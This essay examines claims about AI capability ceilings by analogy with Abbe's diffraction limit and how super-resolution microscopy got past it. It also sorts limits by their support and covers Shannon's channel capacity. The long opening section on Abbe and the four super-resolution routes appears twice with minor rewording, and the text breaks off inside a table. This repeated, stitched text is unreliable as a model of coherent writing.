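# Fundamental and assumption-dependent limits in claims about AI capability ceilings

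## How the diffraction limit was derived and which assumptions fell

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a capability ceiling is a level of performance that, on someone's argument, AI systems cannot exceed. People have proposed many: the world has too little text to train on, or too little electricity, or a theorem shows some task to be too hard, or a system that imitates humans can never be better than they are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the text version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. Pretraining in its familiar form would end, he told the audience, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. (He did not conclude that AI would stop there, and he mentioned several ways it might go on.)

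Judging a claim like this requires a rough idea of how a language model is built. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and repeats the step to produce text. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often many billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, engineers run a very large body of text through the model, much of it from the public web. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable.

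Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts whole tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a fault in a program, and each attempt is scored on whether the answer matches the known answer or the program passes its tests. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. Engineers count the arithmetic of both stages in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP.

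Sutskever's argument assumes that models learn mostly by pretraining on text people have written, and derives a bound on the number of tokens of such text. If that premise changes, the bound may stop mattering. The diffraction limit of the light microscope, which Ernst Abbe derived in 1873, has the same structure, and microscopes have since passed it. It is the standard example of an assumption-dependent limit, which follows correctly from premises a designer can change, whereas a fundamental limit holds for every design.

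### Abbe's derivation

Abbe taught physics at Jena and computed lenses for the instrument maker Carl Zeiss. In *Beiträge zur Theorie des Mikroskops und der mikroskopischen Wahrnehmung* ("Contributions to the theory of the microscope and of microscopic perception"), he reported that fine detail reaches a microscope's image through diffraction, the spreading of light waves at small obstacles, which happens in the specimen before the light reaches any lens. Microscopists of his day had assumed that a microscope forms its image by the same geometry of rays as a telescope or a camera, which Abbe found to be wrong for fine structures.

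The argument is easiest to follow for a specimen of parallel lines a distance d apart, with light of wavelength λ shining straight up through it.

1. Some of the light goes straight on. The rest leaves in side beams, at those angles where the waves from neighbouring lines are in step. For the first side beam, the path from one line must be exactly one wavelength longer than the path from the next, so its angle θ obeys sin θ = λ/d. Finer lines throw the side beam further out.
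2. The direct beam alone produces an even patch of light with no lines in it. The lines appear only where the direct beam and at least one side beam overlap and interfere. So the lens has to catch both.
3. A lens that accepts light up to an angle α from its axis catches the first side beam only if λ/d is no larger than sin α. The finest visible spacing is therefore λ/sin α.
4. Now tilt the illumination, so that the direct beam just enters at one edge of the lens. The side beam can then leave at the opposite edge, twice as far away, and the finest spacing halves to λ/(2 sin α).
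5. Fill the gap between specimen and lens with a liquid of refractive index n. The wavelength inside it shrinks to λ/n, and the result is d = λ/(2n sin α).

Abbe called the product n sin α the numerical aperture (NA), which gives the formula its usual form, d = λ/(2NA). A good oil-immersion lens has an NA of about 1.4 (Passon and Grebe-Ellis, 2016), so for green light of 500 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), d = 500/2.8, or about 180 nm. The bacterium *E. coli* is about 1,000 nm long, so such a microscope can distinguish only five or six lines along its length, too few to show much of its internal structure.

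One of Abbe's own specimens can be used to check the first step. The shell of the diatom *Pleurosigma angulatum*, a single-celled alga, has rows 0.48 micrometres apart and produces six side beams, which Abbe put at about 65 degrees for blue light. Multiplying 0.48 micrometres by the sine of 65 degrees gives 435 nm, which is a blue wavelength. Abbe concluded from the six beams that any structure with the same triangular spacing would send the same light into the lens, so no microscope, however perfect, could show whether the shell had bumps or hollows.

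The 1873 paper states the limit in words. Abbe thought that no immersion liquid could widen the aperture appreciably beyond what 180 degrees in air would give, an NA of 1, so he predicted that microscopes would never resolve details appreciably smaller than half the wavelength of blue light. He added that direct viewing had already reached this limit with the finest known diatom markings and the last line groups on Nobert's ruled test plate, and that photography, which used shorter wavelengths, could go 50% further. His assumption about immersion was the first part of the prediction to fail. His formula still gives the limit at an NA of 1.4, which is 1.4 times finer than he allowed.

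### What the derivation assumes

A second description of the limit shows why better glass, a better camera or more magnification cannot help. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some coarse and some fine. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy* (2014), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a microscope transmits the coarse patterns well, the finer ones progressively worse, and those with a spacing below d not at all. The image therefore lacks the patterns finer than d, and magnifying it cannot restore them.

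For this to be the end of the matter, several things have to be true, and Abbe had no particular reason to write them down:

- The lens collects light far from the specimen, many wavelengths away.
- The light falls evenly across the specimen.
- The specimen responds in proportion to the light: twice the light in, twice the light out.
- Everything in view sends out its light at the same time.
- The observer knows nothing about the object in advance.

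Two of these assumptions had little meaning in 1873, when Abbe was studying light that passed through diatoms and muscle fibre. Biologists later began attaching fluorophores to chosen parts of a cell. These are dye molecules or proteins that absorb light of one colour and glow in another. An experimenter can saturate a fluorophore, switch it off, or detect it individually, which isn't possible with the striped shell of a diatom.

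| Route | Premise it drops | What it reaches | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-field optics | Collection far from the specimen | About 20 nm, at surfaces only | Shown 1992 |
| Structured illumination | Even illumination | Twice as fine as Abbe's d | 1999–2000 |
| STED | Response proportional to the light | 18 nm at 99 times the saturation intensity | Proposed 1994, shown 2000 |
| Single-molecule localization | All molecules glowing at once; no prior knowledge | Position to about 4 nm with 400 photons | Proposed 1995, shown 2006 |

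### The four routes

**Near-field optics.** In step 1 above, sin θ = λ/d has no solution once d is smaller than λ, because a sine cannot exceed 1. The light that would have formed the side beam stays near the surface and, as Physics World's *Optical microscopy* explains, dies away within around a wavelength. An instrument that comes closer than that can still use it. The Irish physicist Edward Synge proposed the idea in 1928. In 1992, Eric Betzig and Jay Trautman put it into practice by lighting a surface through a tiny opening at the tip of a tapered glass fibre, which confined the light to within 20 nm, about a factor of ten below Abbe's limit. Because the tip has to hover over the specimen, the technique can image only the surface, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls it cumbersome.

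Structured illumination uses two interfering beams to project fine stripes onto the specimen. Where the stripes overlap fine detail in the object, they produce a coarser moiré pattern, like the one seen when two net curtains overlap. The lens can transmit this coarser pattern, and a computer uses the known stripe pattern to reconstruct the detail. But a lens also has to project the stripes, so they cannot be finer than Abbe's d. This limits the improvement in resolution to a factor of two, from 180 nm to about 90 nm.

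Dropping one premise improved resolution only by a constant factor, and exceeding that cap requires dropping another. If the light is strong enough to saturate the fluorophores, the bright stripes flatten at the top and their edges sharpen. These sharper edges contain finer patterns than the light that made them. Mats Gustafsson demonstrated this saturated version in 2005.

Stefan Hell moved from Germany to the University of Turku in the early 1990s to pursue the then-controversial idea that an ordinary lens working at a distance could beat the diffraction limit. In 1994, he and Jan Wichmann proposed stimulated emission depletion (STED) in "Breaking the diffraction resolution limit by stimulated emission". In STED, one laser focuses to a spot about as wide as Abbe's d and excites the fluorophores in it. A second laser, with a ring-shaped beam and a dark centre, then forces excited molecules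 back to their ground state before they can fluoresce. Only those near the dark centre still glow, and the instrument sweeps this small glowing region across the sample.

Neither beam is any sharper than Abbe allows. The gain comes from saturation. Call Is the intensity at which the ring switches off about half the molecules, and I the intensity at its brightest. Near the dark centre the ring's light grows with the square of the distance, so the point where it reaches Is moves inward as the square root of I/Is. Hence the formula:

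d = λ / (2NA · √(1 + I/Is))

With the ring off, I is zero and the formula reduces to Abbe's expression. With I/Is = 99, the square root is 10, and the 180 nm spot shrinks to about 18 nm. The formula sets no minimum spot size, but shrinking the spot by another factor of ten takes a ring intensity of about 10,000 times Is.

Hell's group first demonstrated STED experimentally in 2000, improving resolution in depth from about 500 nm to 100 nm. *Microscopy's Cutting Edge*, in Optics & Photonics News, calls STED the first technique to get meaningfully past Abbe's limit. That is right for microscopes that work at a distance, but it leaves out the near-field result of 1992.

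Single-molecule localization relies on knowing that a blurred spot comes from one molecule. The observer can then locate the molecule by finding the centre of the spot, with an error far smaller than the spot's width. Each photon lands at a random position within the spot, and the average of N positions has an error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the spot. For σ = 75 nm (a spot roughly 180 nm across at half its peak intensity) and 400 photons, the error is 75/20, a little under 4 nm. The Academy's text uses Abbe's d in place of σ, a cruder convention that would give 9 nm.

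Molecules in a cell are hard to locate individually because so many lie close together. To show a structure at 20 nm resolution, the labels must sit no more than 10 nm apart, so a few hundred of them share each blurred spot. In 1995 Betzig proposed making only a sparse set distinguishable at once, locating those, and building the dense picture from many sparse ones, but he had no good means of doing it. Two years later W. E. Moerner's group found that single molecules of a mutant green fluorescent protein blinked, went dark, and lit up again under 405 nm light. In 2002 George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz made a variant that starts dark and switches on when illuminated at 413 nm. With proteins of this kind, Betzig and his collaborators could light a few molecules, locate them, bleach them permanently, and repeat with the next few. They published images of a lysosome, a small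 compartment of the cell, in 2006, and the groups of Xiaowei Zhuang and Samuel Hess published closely related methods the same year.

*Grenze der Auflösung* ("Limit of resolution"), a set of German lecture slides, argues that optical resolution has no bound in principle, even without new techniques, and depends only on signal strength and noise. This argument predates the new techniques. *What is superresolution microscopy?* (2014) recounts that, from the 1950s on, researchers objected that the classical treatments ignored the brightness of the image. Two dots closer than d make a slightly broader blur than one dot does, so someone who knew there were two dots could work out the gap between them, given enough light. This was correct, but for decades it produced only rudimentary demonstrations. According to the article, the new development is that experimenters now create the prior knowledge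 themselves, using switching that makes it very likely that a spot holds one molecule. I think the slides are right about the mathematics, but the progress came from dyes, since the mathematics did not produce a microscope on its own.

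## How the diffraction limit was derived and which assumptions fell

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a capability ceiling is a level of performance that, on someone's argument, AI systems cannot exceed. People have proposed many: the world has too little text to train on, or too little electricity, or a theorem shows some task to be too hard, or a system that imitates humans can never be better than they are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the text version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. Pretraining in its familiar form would end, he told the audience, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. (He did not conclude that AI would stop there, and he mentioned several ways it might go on.)

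Judging a claim like this requires a rough idea of how a language model is made. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and repeats the process to produce text. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often many billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, engineers run a very large body of text through the model, much of it from the public web. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable.

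Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts whole tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, and each attempt gets a score based on whether the answer matches or the program passes its tests. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Engineers count the arithmetic of both stages in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP.

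Sutskever's argument assumes that models learn mostly by pretraining on text people have written, and derives a bound on the number of tokens of such text. If that assumption changes, the bound may stop mattering. Ernst Abbe's 1873 derivation of the diffraction limit of the light microscope has the same structure, and microscopes have since passed that limit. The diffraction limit is an assumption-dependent limit, a bound that follows correctly from premises a designer can change, whereas a fundamental limit holds for every design.

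### Abbe's derivation

Abbe taught at Jena and computed lenses for the instrument maker Carl Zeiss. In *Beiträge zur Theorie des Mikroskops und der mikroskopischen Wahrnehmung* ("Contributions to the theory of the microscope and of microscopic perception"), he reported that the image of fine detail depends on diffraction, the spreading of light waves at small obstacles. This diffraction happens in the specimen, before the light reaches any lens. For fine structures, his finding contradicted the assumption of microscopists of his day that a microscope forms its image by the same geometry of rays as a telescope or a camera.

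The argument is easiest to follow for a specimen of parallel lines a distance d apart, with light of wavelength λ shining straight up through it.

1. Some of the light goes straight on. The rest leaves in side beams, at those angles where the waves from neighbouring lines are in step. For the first side beam, the path from one line must be exactly one wavelength longer than the path from the next, so its angle θ obeys sin θ = λ/d. Finer lines throw the side beam further out.
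2. The direct beam alone produces an even patch of light with no lines in it. The lines appear only where the direct beam and at least one side beam overlap and interfere. So the lens has to catch both.
3. A lens that accepts light up to an angle α from its axis catches the first side beam only if λ/d is no larger than sin α. The finest visible spacing is therefore λ/sin α.
4. Now tilt the illumination, so that the direct beam just enters at one edge of the lens. The side beam can then enter at the opposite edge, twice as far away, and the finest spacing halves to λ/(2 sin α).
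5. Fill the gap between specimen and lens with a liquid of refractive index n. The wavelength inside it shrinks to λ/n, and the result is d = λ/(2n sin α).

Abbe called the product n sin α the numerical aperture (NA), which gives the formula its usual form, d = λ/(2NA). Passon and Grebe-Ellis (2016), who go through the same steps, say an oil-immersion lens can reach an NA of about 1.4. For green light of 500 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), that makes d = 500/2.8, or about 180 nm. The bacterium *E. coli* is about 1,000 nm long, so such a microscope can distinguish only five or six lines along its length, too few to show its interior in much detail.

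The first step can be checked against one of Abbe's own specimens, the shell of the diatom *Pleurosigma angulatum*, a single-celled alga. Its rows lie 0.48 micrometres apart, and it diffracts light into six side beams, which Abbe put at about 65 degrees for blue light. Multiplying 0.48 by the sine of 65 degrees gives 0.435 micrometres, or 435 nm, which is a blue wavelength. Abbe concluded from the six beams that any structure with the same triangular spacing would send the same light into the lens, so no microscope, however perfect, could show whether the shell had bumps or hollows.

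Abbe's 1873 paper states the limit in words. Abbe thought that no immersion liquid could widen the aperture appreciably beyond what 180 degrees in air would give, an NA of 1. He therefore predicted that microscopes would never resolve detail appreciably finer than half the wavelength of blue light. He added that direct viewing had already reached this limit, with the finest known diatom markings and the last line groups on Nobert's ruled test plate, and that photography, which used shorter wavelengths, could resolve detail one and a half times as fine. His guess about immersion was the first part to fail. At an NA of 1.4, his own formula gives a limit 1.4 times finer than he thought possible.

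### What the derivation assumes

The limit can also be explained by treating any picture as a sum of striped patterns, some coarse and some fine. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy* (2014), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a microscope transmits the finer patterns progressively worse, and those with a spacing below d not at all. Because those patterns are missing from the image, a better camera or more magnification cannot recover them.

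For this to be the end of the matter, several things have to be true, and Abbe had no particular reason to write them down:

- The lens collects light far from the specimen, many wavelengths away.
- The light falls evenly across the specimen.
- The specimen responds in proportion to the light: twice the light in, twice the light out.
- Everything in view sends out its light at the same time.
- The observer knows nothing about the object in advance.

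Some of these assumptions hardly had a meaning in 1873, when Abbe was studying light passing through diatoms and muscle fibre. Biologists later began using fluorophores, which are dye molecules or proteins that absorb light of one colour and glow in another, and which can be attached to chosen parts of a cell. An experimenter can manipulate fluorophores in ways that are impossible with a diatom's shell, such as switching them off.

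| Route | Premise it drops | What it reaches | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-field optics | Collection far from the specimen | About 20 nm, at surfaces only | Shown 1992 |
| Structured illumination | Even illumination | Twice as fine as Abbe's d | 1999–2000 |
| STED | Response proportional to the light | 18 nm at 99 times the saturation intensity | Proposed 1994, shown 2000 |
| Single-molecule localization | All molecules glowing at once; no prior knowledge | Position to about 4 nm with 400 photons | Proposed 1995, shown 2006 |

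### The four routes

Near-field optics exploits a gap in step 1. The equation sin θ = λ/d has no solution once d is smaller than λ, because a sine cannot exceed 1. The light that would have formed the side beam still exists, but it stays near the surface and, according to Physics World's *Optical microscopy*, dies away within around a wavelength. An instrument that comes closer than that can use it. The Irish physicist Edward Synge proposed this in 1928. Eric Betzig and Jay Trautman produced a practical version in 1992, when they lit a surface through a narrow opening and confined the light to within 20 nm, about a tenth of Abbe's limit. However, the tip has to hover over the specimen and can image only its surface, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the technique cumbersome.

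In structured illumination, two beams interfere to project a fine striped pattern onto the specimen. Where the stripes overlap fine detail in the object, they produce a coarser moiré pattern, like the one seen when two net curtains overlap. The lens can transmit this coarser pattern, and a computer can use the known positions of the stripes to reconstruct the detail. But the stripes also pass through a lens, so they cannot be finer than Abbe's d. This limits the improvement in resolution to a factor of two, from 180 nm to about 90 nm.

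Dropping one assumption improved resolution only by a constant factor. Removing the limit also requires dropping the assumption that fluorescence is proportional to the intensity of the light. Light strong enough to saturate the fluorophores flattens the tops of the bright stripes of fluorescence and sharpens their edges, which contain finer patterns than the light itself. Mats Gustafsson demonstrated this saturated version in 2005.

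Stimulated emission depletion (STED) microscopy had already depended on saturation. Stefan Hell moved from Germany to the University of Turku in the early 1990s to pursue the then-controversial idea that an ordinary lens working at a distance could beat the diffraction limit. He and Jan Wichmann proposed the method in 1994 in "Breaking the diffraction resolution limit by stimulated emission". In STED, one laser beam excites the fluorophores in an ordinary focused spot, about as wide as Abbe's d. A second beam, shaped like a ring with a dark centre, forces the excited molecules back to their ground state before they can fluoresce. Only those near the dark centre still glow, and the instrument sweeps this small glowing region across the sample.

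Neither beam is any sharper than Abbe allows. Call Is the intensity at which the ring switches off about half the molecules, and I the intensity at its brightest. Near the dark centre the ring's light grows with the square of the distance, so the radius at which it reaches Is shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of I/Is. Hence the formula:

d = λ / (2NA · √(1 + I/Is))

With the ring off, I is zero and the formula reduces to Abbe's expression. When I/Is = 99, the square root is 10 and the 180 nm spot shrinks to about 18 nm. The formula sets no minimum spot size, but shrinking the spot by another factor of ten requires a ring intensity of about 10,000 times Is.

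Hell's group gave the first experimental proof in 2000, when it improved depth resolution from about 500 nm to 100 nm. Optics & Photonics News' *Microscopy's Cutting Edge* lists STED as the first technique to get meaningfully past Abbe's limit. That is right for microscopes that work at a distance, but it leaves out the 1992 near-field result.

Single-molecule localization relies on knowing in advance that a blurred spot comes from one molecule. The observer can then locate the molecule by finding the centre of the spot, with an error much smaller than the spot's width. Each photon lands at a random place within the spot, and the average of N such places has an error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the spot. For σ = 75 nm (a spot roughly 180 nm across at half its height) and 400 photons, the error is 75/20, a little under 4 nm. The Academy's text uses Abbe's d instead of σ,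 a cruder convention that would give 9 nm.

The difficulty is that molecules in a cell are too close together to be seen one at a time. To show a structure at 20 nm resolution, the labels must sit no more than about 10 nm apart, which puts a few hundred of them in each blurred spot. In 1995 Betzig proposed making only a sparse set of labels distinguishable at once, locating those, and combining many such sets into a dense image. He had no good way to do this. W. E. Moerner, who in 1989 had been the first to detect a single fluorophore in a dense medium, in a crystal at 4 K, provided one. In 1997 his group found that single molecules of a mutant green fluorescent protein blinked, went dark, and became active again under 405 nm light. In 2002 George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz made a variant that starts dark and switches on under 413 nm light.

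A protein of this kind let Betzig and his collaborators light up a few molecules, locate them, permanently bleach them and repeat with the next few. In 2006 they published images of a lysosome, a small compartment of the cell. The groups of Xiaowei Zhuang and Samuel Hess published closely related methods the same year.

*Grenze der Auflösung* ("Limit of resolution"), a set of German lecture slides, argues that the diffraction limit was never a limit in principle, because only signal strength and noise bound optical resolution, with or without the new techniques. The argument is older than those techniques. According to *What is superresolution microscopy?* (2014), researchers from the 1950s on objected that the classical treatments had ignored the brightness of the image. Two dots closer than d make a blur slightly different in shape from the blur of one dot, so with enough light, and the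 knowledge that there are two dots, one could work out the gap. For decades this reasoning produced only rudimentary demonstrations. According to the article, what changed is that experimenters can now create the prior knowledge themselves, by using switching to make it very likely that a spot holds one molecule. The slides seem right about the mathematics, but switchable proteins gave researchers the sharper microscope that the mathematics alone had not.

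### What did not fall

Betzig, Hell and Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize for getting round a 0.2-micrometre limit that the prize citation, *How the optical microscope became a nanoscope* (2014), calls a "presumed scientific limitation". People had wrongly presumed that the limit applied to every light microscope. Abbe's formula still holds for the instrument he described and for parts of the new ones. Neither STED beam focuses more tightly than the formula permits, and each molecule in a localization image appears as a blur of the usual width.

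Other constraints have taken its place, and some are severe. Localization error falls only with the square root of the photon count, so going from 4 nm to 1 nm at σ = 75 nm takes 5,625 photons from one molecule instead of 400, and a fluorophore emits a limited number before it bleaches. A 4 nm error is also not the same as 4 nm resolution. *Recognizing the diffraction limit* distinguishes the precision of locating a single object from the ability to tell an unknown number of identical objects apart, which depends on how densely the labels cover the structure. Denser labels take longer to image. With labels every 10 nm, a square 180 nm wide holds 18 × 18 = 324 of them. If only about one can glow in each picture, the camera needs more than 300 pictures at a minimum, and the specimen must stay still throughout.

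STED's corresponding drawback is that it needs intense light. The Academy concedes that intense beams may damage tissue but argues that better methods can overcome this obstacle, unlike a hard physical limit, for example by switching molecules off in ways that need less intensity. That is a fair description of the formula, but living tissue tolerates only a finite amount of light, and the resolution achievable in a given cell now depends on the cell and the dye.

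Abbe made two forecasts that are hard to reconcile. In *The Resolution Revolution* (1994), Carmichael quotes him in translation, with the date 1876, as hoping that human genius might one day pass the limit, with instruments that "will only share the term microscope with the instruments of our time". But in his chapter of Abbe, Kronecker and colleagues' *Bericht über die wissenschaftlichen Apparate auf der Londoner internationalen Ausstellung* (1878), a report on the scientific instruments at the London exhibition of 1876, he wrote that progress would come from better lens designs, better workmanship and new kinds of glass. Efforts that defined the task in a fundamentally different way, he wrote, would fail at the barriers that the nature of things puts up against human illusions. Nothing in his derivation supports that last claim. The pessimism lasted, though. Weisenburger and Sandoghdar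 (2014), in *Light Microscopy*, write that Abbe's formulation led generations of scientists to believe that light could not resolve structures below its wavelength or be used to study single molecules. Hell and Wichmann's paper appeared 121 years after Abbe's.

### The same optics in chip-making

Chip-makers use the microscope's optics in reverse. They shine light through a mask, a kind of stencil, and a lens projects the pattern onto a light-sensitive layer on the silicon. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) applies Abbe's limit to the industry's lasers, which have a wavelength of 193 nm. With an NA of 1.4, the smallest feature would be λ/2.8, or 69 nm, so these lasers should have been unable to make transistors with 65 nm features. Manufacturers nonetheless used them for the 45 to 22 nm technology nodes (a node is a generation of chip-making) and then for 14 nm.

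Markov credits asymmetric illumination and computational lithography. Asymmetric illumination is related to the tilted light that accounts for the factor of two in Abbe's limit. In computational lithography, engineers calculate how blur will distort a pattern and shift the edges of the mask until the blurred image matches the intended pattern, even if the mask no longer looks like the circuit.

Markov's example is weak support for his comment that "some limits are formulated to be broken". Abbe's d is the distance from one line to the next, which includes a line and a gap. At d = 69 nm, a line and a gap of equal width are each about 34 nm wide, so a 45 nm line is already within the limit. The rule that failed had treated a bound on spacing as a bound on width. Node names are also a poor guide here, since by the 22 nm generation they no longer gave the measured width of any one feature. Lines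 spaced less than 69 nm apart do need another method, and Markov names multiple patterning, which keeps each exposure within Abbe's limit by printing a dense pattern as several sparse ones, much as Betzig imaged his molecules in sparse subsets.

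## Sorting limits by what they rest on

Some microscopes got past Abbe's limit because it applied to only one kind of microscope, though people had taken it to apply to all of them. Other claims are also called limits, some with firmer support than Abbe's and some with much less. The table sorts limits by their support, strongest first.

| Support | Example | What it rules out | How it could give way |
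|---|---|---|---|
| Proven theorem | The halting problem | One program that can tell, for every program and input, whether it will ever stop | An error in the proof |
| Well-tested physical law | The speed of light | Any signal faster than about 300,000 km per second | Relativity turns out to be wrong |
| Unproven conjecture | P ≠ NP | Fast exact methods for a large family of routing, scheduling and similar problems | Someone finds such a method |
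| Bound on one class of designs | Abbe's limit | Detail finer than λ/(2NA) in an ordinary light microscope | Someone builds a different kind of microscope |
| Extrapolated trend | Forecasts of the end of Moore's law | Further shrinking of chip components after some date | Engineers solve the next problem |

Alan Turing proved the halting result in 1936. Markov calls it a rare proven case among the limits from the theory of algorithms, most of which are conjectures. The best known of these conjectures is P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a proposed solution is quick to check but no quick method can find one. Strong evidence supports it, but nobody has proved it.

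Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, is a trend that people observed and then planned around. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number would double every year, and ten years later he changed this to every two years (Mollick 2006). Forecasts of the law's end have also varied. In 2012, Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reported that even optimists, including Moore, expected trouble in about a decade. Markov reported in 2014 that the industry's own roadmap put its end 10 to 20 years away. By 2015, some people thought it had already ended, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*.

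These dates are judgements about which obstacles engineers will overcome, not conclusions derived from premises that others could check. Such judgements can also be too hopeful. The same roadmap once predicted that processors would run at 10 GHz by the 45 nm generation, but that generation ran at 3 to 4 GHz. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing forecast 50 physical qubits by 2012. Markov blames both errors on assuming solutions long before anyone had developed them and on overlooking important limits.

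### Why "fundamental" is a matter of degree

A derivation that starts from the speed of light has a premise, just as Abbe's did. Speech sent through a geostationary satellite, 35,800 km above the equator, takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the listener, but only if nothing carries a signal faster than light. Unlike Abbe's premise that the specimen is evenly lit, this one can't be changed by a designer. It could also hardly be wrong unless much of relativity were wrong too. Engineers use relativity to correct the clocks of navigation satellites and to design particle accelerators, and if it failed, a century of experiments would need another explanation.

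P ≠ NP has only the first of these properties. No designer can change whether it is true, but Donald Knuth, a founder of the analysis of algorithms, argues that P = NP would contradict nothing now known. If he is right, P ≠ NP could turn out to be false without changing the rest of mathematics.

Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable is about Turing machines, which are mathematical objects. Applying it to real computers requires assuming that no physical device can compute what a Turing machine can't. The logician Robin Gandy argued for this in the case of mechanical devices that work in discrete steps. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), his argument depends on two physical assumptions, one about how densely a device can store information and one about how fast signals travel. So for real machines, the top row of the table depends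 on the second.

### From the theorem to the ceiling

A capability ceiling can depend on assumptions even when it is derived from an unconditional theorem. The theorem bounds some quantity, and a further premise has to connect that quantity to what people care about. For example, relativity limits the speed of a signal, but callers care about the delay, which also depends on the distance. A hop through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second at minimum, but satellites 550 km up cut that minimum to under 4 milliseconds without any signal going faster.

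Likewise, the halting problem implies that nobody can check software for endless loops only if useful checking means checking every possible program. As Markov points out, programmers reviewing each other's code and teachers marking exams routinely settle the question for particular programs.

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, argues that physicists have often drawn conclusions from impossibility results that the results cannot support. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that quantum mechanics could not be completed with hidden variables, meaning unobserved properties that would fix in advance the outcomes for which the theory gives only probabilities. A few years later Grete Hermann objected that one of his assumptions was equivalent to his conclusion, but her objection went largely unnoticed, and in 1963 two physicists still described the matter as decisively settled.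 In 1966 John Bell wrote that "the formal proof of von Neumann does not justify his informal conclusion", though Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misconstrued von Neumann's claim.

In Dardashti's main example, nobody had listed the faulty premise. During the 1960s, physicists wanted to combine the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries that relate one kind of particle to another. Several proved versions of a theorem that this was impossible, each time trying to use weaker assumptions. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved the version that ended most of the work. It had five stated conditions, which physicists did not try to weaken.

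Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with quite different aims built theories, now called supersymmetric, that combined the two kinds of symmetry anyway. None of them was trying to avoid the theorem, though one group, Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino, mentioned the conflict in a footnote to their second paper. The theorem's proof is correct, but Coleman and Mandula had assumed that an ordinary Lie algebra describes the symmetries. Such an algebra has rules for the difference AB − BA of two operations A and B, whereas supersymmetry also has rules for the sum AB + BA.

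### Tight and loose bounds

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will improve itself without end, has appealed to "many fundamental limits within the universe". Roman Yampolskiy's reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), also cites his own earlier survey of such limits. The speed of light, quantum noise and gravity restrict what any hardware can compute. Some problems also have a best possible solution. For example, a program that plays checkers perfectly cannot get any better at it.

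Perfect play in checkers is a real capability ceiling, and programs have reached it. The physical limits are equally real, but we can't tell from their existence alone how far away they are. A bound is tight if it is close to what present systems achieve, and loose if it is too far beyond them to constrain anything yet.

The two kinds of limit can be many orders of magnitude apart. Markov's review in *Nature* cites calculations by Seth Lloyd and Lawrence Krauss that start from basic physics and give Moore's law 150 and 600 more years. At one doubling every two years, 150 years is 75 doublings, a factor of about 4 × 10^22. The industry roadmap's 10 to 20 years is 5 to 10 doublings, a factor of between 32 and about 1,000. The 150-year estimate is no use to an engineer planning the next few generations of chips.

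Markov generally finds that engineers can often get around the limits of particular technologies, that first-principles limits on energy and power are very loose, and that reasonably tight limits are rare. The insulating layer in a transistor illustrates the first point. By the early 2010s it was only a few atoms thick, so current leaked through it and a few missing atoms could alter how the transistor behaved. A layer still can't be thinner than one atom, but engineers no longer needed a thinner layer once they had reshaped the transistor, putting a thicker one around a fin of silicon, a shape that controls the current better. Markov does find a reasonably tight limit on communication, because signals between parallel processors have to cross physical space.

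He advises examining a limit's assumptions once it is close enough to obstruct progress, since understanding them is a key to getting round it, and ignoring limits that are hopelessly loose. This seems right, with three reservations. "Often" and "rare" are his judgement as a reviewer, based on the cases he collected, and he gives no rate. He notes that getting round one limit tends to lead to a secondary one. The advice is also less useful against a theorem that already covers every design.

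### A limit that held

Claude Shannon proved a theorem of that kind in 1948. Every communication channel, such as a telephone line or a radio link, has a capacity in bits per second. At any rate below the capacity, a sender who encodes messages suitably can make errors as rare as desired, and at any rate above it no code can. For a channel of bandwidth W, in hertz, with random noise spread evenly across the band, Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, give the capacity as

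C = W log₂(1 + SNR)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average signal power S divided by the average noise power N. A counting argument, here without its finer points, shows where the formula comes from.

1. A channel of bandwidth W carries at most 2W independent numbers per second. A message lasting one second is therefore a list of n = 2W numbers, which one can picture as a point in n-dimensional space.
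2. Noise shifts the point. When n is large the shift is almost exactly √(nN), so the received point lies in a small ball of that radius around the one sent.
3. The limit on signal power keeps all the received points inside a large ball of radius √(n(S + N)).
4. The receiver can tell messages apart only if their small balls hardly overlap. Volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of the radius, so at most (1 + S/N)^(n/2) small balls fit.
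5. The number of bits is the logarithm of that count, (n/2) log₂(1 + S/N). With n = 2W, this is W log₂(1 + SNR).

Any code, however clever, is a choice of points, and the count covers every choice. Abbe's derivation never covered every microscope in this way.

Shannon proved that good codes exist but gave no practical way to decode them, and it took about half a century to find good codes that could be decoded in practice. The gaps below, from Costello and Forney, are measured from the limit for each system's own data rate. They are in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is about a factor of two.

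| Method | Gap to Shannon's limit | Signal power, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6 |
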